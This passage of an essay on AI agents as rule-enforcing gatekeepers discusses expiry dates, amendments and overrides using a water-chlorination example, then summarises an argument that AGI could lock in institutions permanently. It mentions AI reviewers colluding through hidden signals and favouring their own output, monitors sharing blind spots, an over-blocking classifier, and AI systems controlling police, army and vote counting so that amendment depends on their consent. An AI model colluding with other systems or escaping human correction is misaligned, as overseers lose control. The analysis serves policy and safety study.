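An expiry date can apply to the rule or to the agent's permission, with very different effects. A rule that lapses after five years doesn't help the engineer on the night of the burst main, but officials must eventually defend it against the complaints it has caused. The attacker can also read the date and, if officials forget to renew the rule, give his overdose the next day. Disabled gamers lost their copyright exemption in a similar way when nobody applied to renew it. Officials could reduce this danger by having an older, tested limit return when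 the newer one expires.

If the agent's permission expires, the system becomes stricter. Suppose the permission lasts an hour unless the control centre renews it. Someone who steals the agent's credential and cuts the connection can use it for an hour at most. But if a flood brings down the network for two hours, an engineer who needs the agent during that time also loses it. A permission that lasted a day would keep the agent available to her through most network failures, but it would also let the thief use the credential for up to 24 hours.

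An amendment procedure would let officials correct both mistakes by exempting pipes that are shut off and adding a minimum dose. The changes would come too late for the engineer but would help the next one. Without one, the rule would be as hard to correct as an unalterable smart contract, and attackers could keep turning off the chlorine.

Attackers would also have reason to target the amendment procedure, because a forged amendment could loosen the rule at every waterworks at once. A thirty-day delay before any change took effect would give people time to notice, but the rule would still lack a minimum dose for those thirty days, leaving the town exposed. Officials could instead let changes that tighten the rule take effect at once and delay those that loosen it. That is a reasonable compromise, but it tends to make rules stricter over time, because anyone who wants a rule relaxed has to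 wait. Fast restrictions can also harm people, as when Anthropic's hurried new classifier for Fable 5 blocked routine programming more often.

AULA's learning component would look for acts that reviewers regularly approve, then propose an amendment to allow them automatically. Such an amendment could have spared the next engineer a wait. But if reviewers had approved requests without reading them, the new rule would be based on careless approvals. A component that drafts amendments would be a small, early case of the AI lawmaking that Kolt foresees. AULA leaves the final approval to a person, who needs enough time to examine the proposal.

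Whatever the procedure, officials have to keep the old versions. A legislature can change the law retrospectively, so a court that later asks whether the gatekeeper should have blocked the engineer must know both which law applied that night and which version the gatekeeper used.

### Why designers resist exceptions

Some designers would give the engineer no override. Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of automatic control, warned in 1960 that a machine could act so quickly and irrevocably that its user would not know enough to intervene in time. He concluded that such a machine must be given the purpose its user really wants. On this view, people should exercise their judgment when they write the rule, because they may not have time to later.

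Mistaken exceptions also do much more harm when nobody can undo the result. A court that wrongly excuses a speeding driver can be stricter next time, but officials who wrongly approve the release of a deadly virus may have no chance to apply the lesson. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a reviewer wrongly grants one dishonest request in a thousand, a program that makes 5,000 independent attempts has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

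Replacing the reviewer with an AI may not help. Blycha and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents colluded through hidden signals, and others in which a language model rated its own writing above other models' writing. Three independent checks that each miss one attack in ten will all miss only one in a thousand, but three checks by the same model may all miss the same one in ten. AULA limits the damage, because a deceived or disloyal learning component might fail to stop an act but could not authorise one that the rules forbid.

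The case for refusing exceptions depends on how much worse it is to approve an attack than to block an honest request. Suppose one override request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and reviewers approve every honest request and catch nine attackers in ten. They will then approve about one attack for every 100,000 honest requests, so allowing overrides does more good than harm only if an approved attack is less than about 100,000 times as bad as a wrongful block. A delayed repair to a water main could be serious enough to justify an override. An override is much harder to justify for experiments on a virus that could kill millions, where a wrongful block would usually only delay research.

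The strongest objection is that blocking an act is not always safe. If the engineer were trying to stop a cholera outbreak, the gatekeeper's refusal could kill people. A specification that compares an act with doing nothing would permit a risky treatment when inaction is riskier, but a flat limit of 4 milligrams can't make that exception. Designers who reject overrides therefore need to be confident that doing nothing is safe in every situation the rule covers, which is hard to know in advance.

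A rule that allows no exceptions can still be changed. A legislature could forbid any override at the pump and correct the limit the following month. AULA would also preserve some of the warnings that Custers values in disobedience, because its record of denied acts would show officials how often the limit had stopped engineers, though it would omit engineers who had learned not to ask.

### How AI could preserve institutions

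A rule that never expires and can't be overridden or amended could outlast everyone who agreed to it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could keep an institution faithful to its original goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They argue that such an institution would be possible but say much less about whether anyone will build one.

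Their first premise is that the institution could preserve its goals in detail. Writing preserves only part of what people think. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, about a moral problem that new technology has created. An AI could spend years discussing difficult cases with an institution's founders, and later generations could consult a stored copy of it. Keeping several copies protects the information from errors. If three copies each have a 1 per cent chance of error in a given place, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, the chance that most are wrong falls to about 0.001 per cent.

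The second premise is that AI systems would carry out these goals faithfully. This requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and his co-authors say nobody has solved it yet. The systems would also have to keep the same goals while learning about a changing world. The researchers suggest restarting an original copy to decide hard questions, or letting many slightly different copies vote.

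The third premise is that nobody could overthrow the institution. The paper assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have set it up and given it the means to defend itself. Past governments fell to invasions and rebellions, and changed when their leaders died. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and AI systems need not die. They also would not refuse orders, as soldiers sometimes do and as Lessig's missile crews could. The paper cites an estimate that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer without ageing, so ageing may matter less than one would expect, and the loss of people who can refuse orders may matter more to the argument.

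The premise about preserving information is the most secure, but mistakes would be preserved too. Five perfect copies of the waterworks rule would all lack the minimum dose. Copying and voting correct independent errors, but the AI systems might all share a misunderstanding from the beginning, and restarting the original would bring it back. Finnveden and his co-authors recognise that systems might go wrong together in unfamiliar situations. They suggest that an institution could avoid those situations by halting some kinds of philosophy or even technological progress, though a society that stopped developing might be less able to survive.

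The third premise ignores most of the political difficulty, because countries would have to agree on what to preserve and then give up the power to change their minds. Forethought's paper itself describes agreement as a bigger obstacle than cost. It suggests that AI might make agreement easier, because rivals could build systems that enforce a compromise and that neither side could later abandon.

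The paper also offers a reason to expect that some features of society will eventually become permanent. If this has even a small fixed chance of happening each year, it will almost certainly happen given enough time. At 0.1 per cent a year, for example, the chance is about 86 per cent over 2,000 years. But the annual chance might fall. If it halved every century, the total chance would never exceed about 18 per cent. Finnveden and his co-authors would answer that if lasting change of this kind has become permanently unlikely, the world is already stable in an important way.

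They think some stability may be good, since people might want to protect basic human rights for ever or prevent anyone from using a weapon that could destroy civilisation. They suggest that an institution might be allowed to change only through a few approved routes, such as democratic votes. That would combine strict enforcement with a way to amend the rules, but the amendment procedure would need protection too. If the same AI systems controlled the police, the army and the counting of votes, people could amend the rules only as long as those systems accepted the result.

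A dominant government also wouldn't have to choose permanence at the outset. According to Finnveden and his co-authors, it could first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to extend its security to a few hundred years. An expiry date would interrupt this only if the people deciding on renewal were free to refuse.
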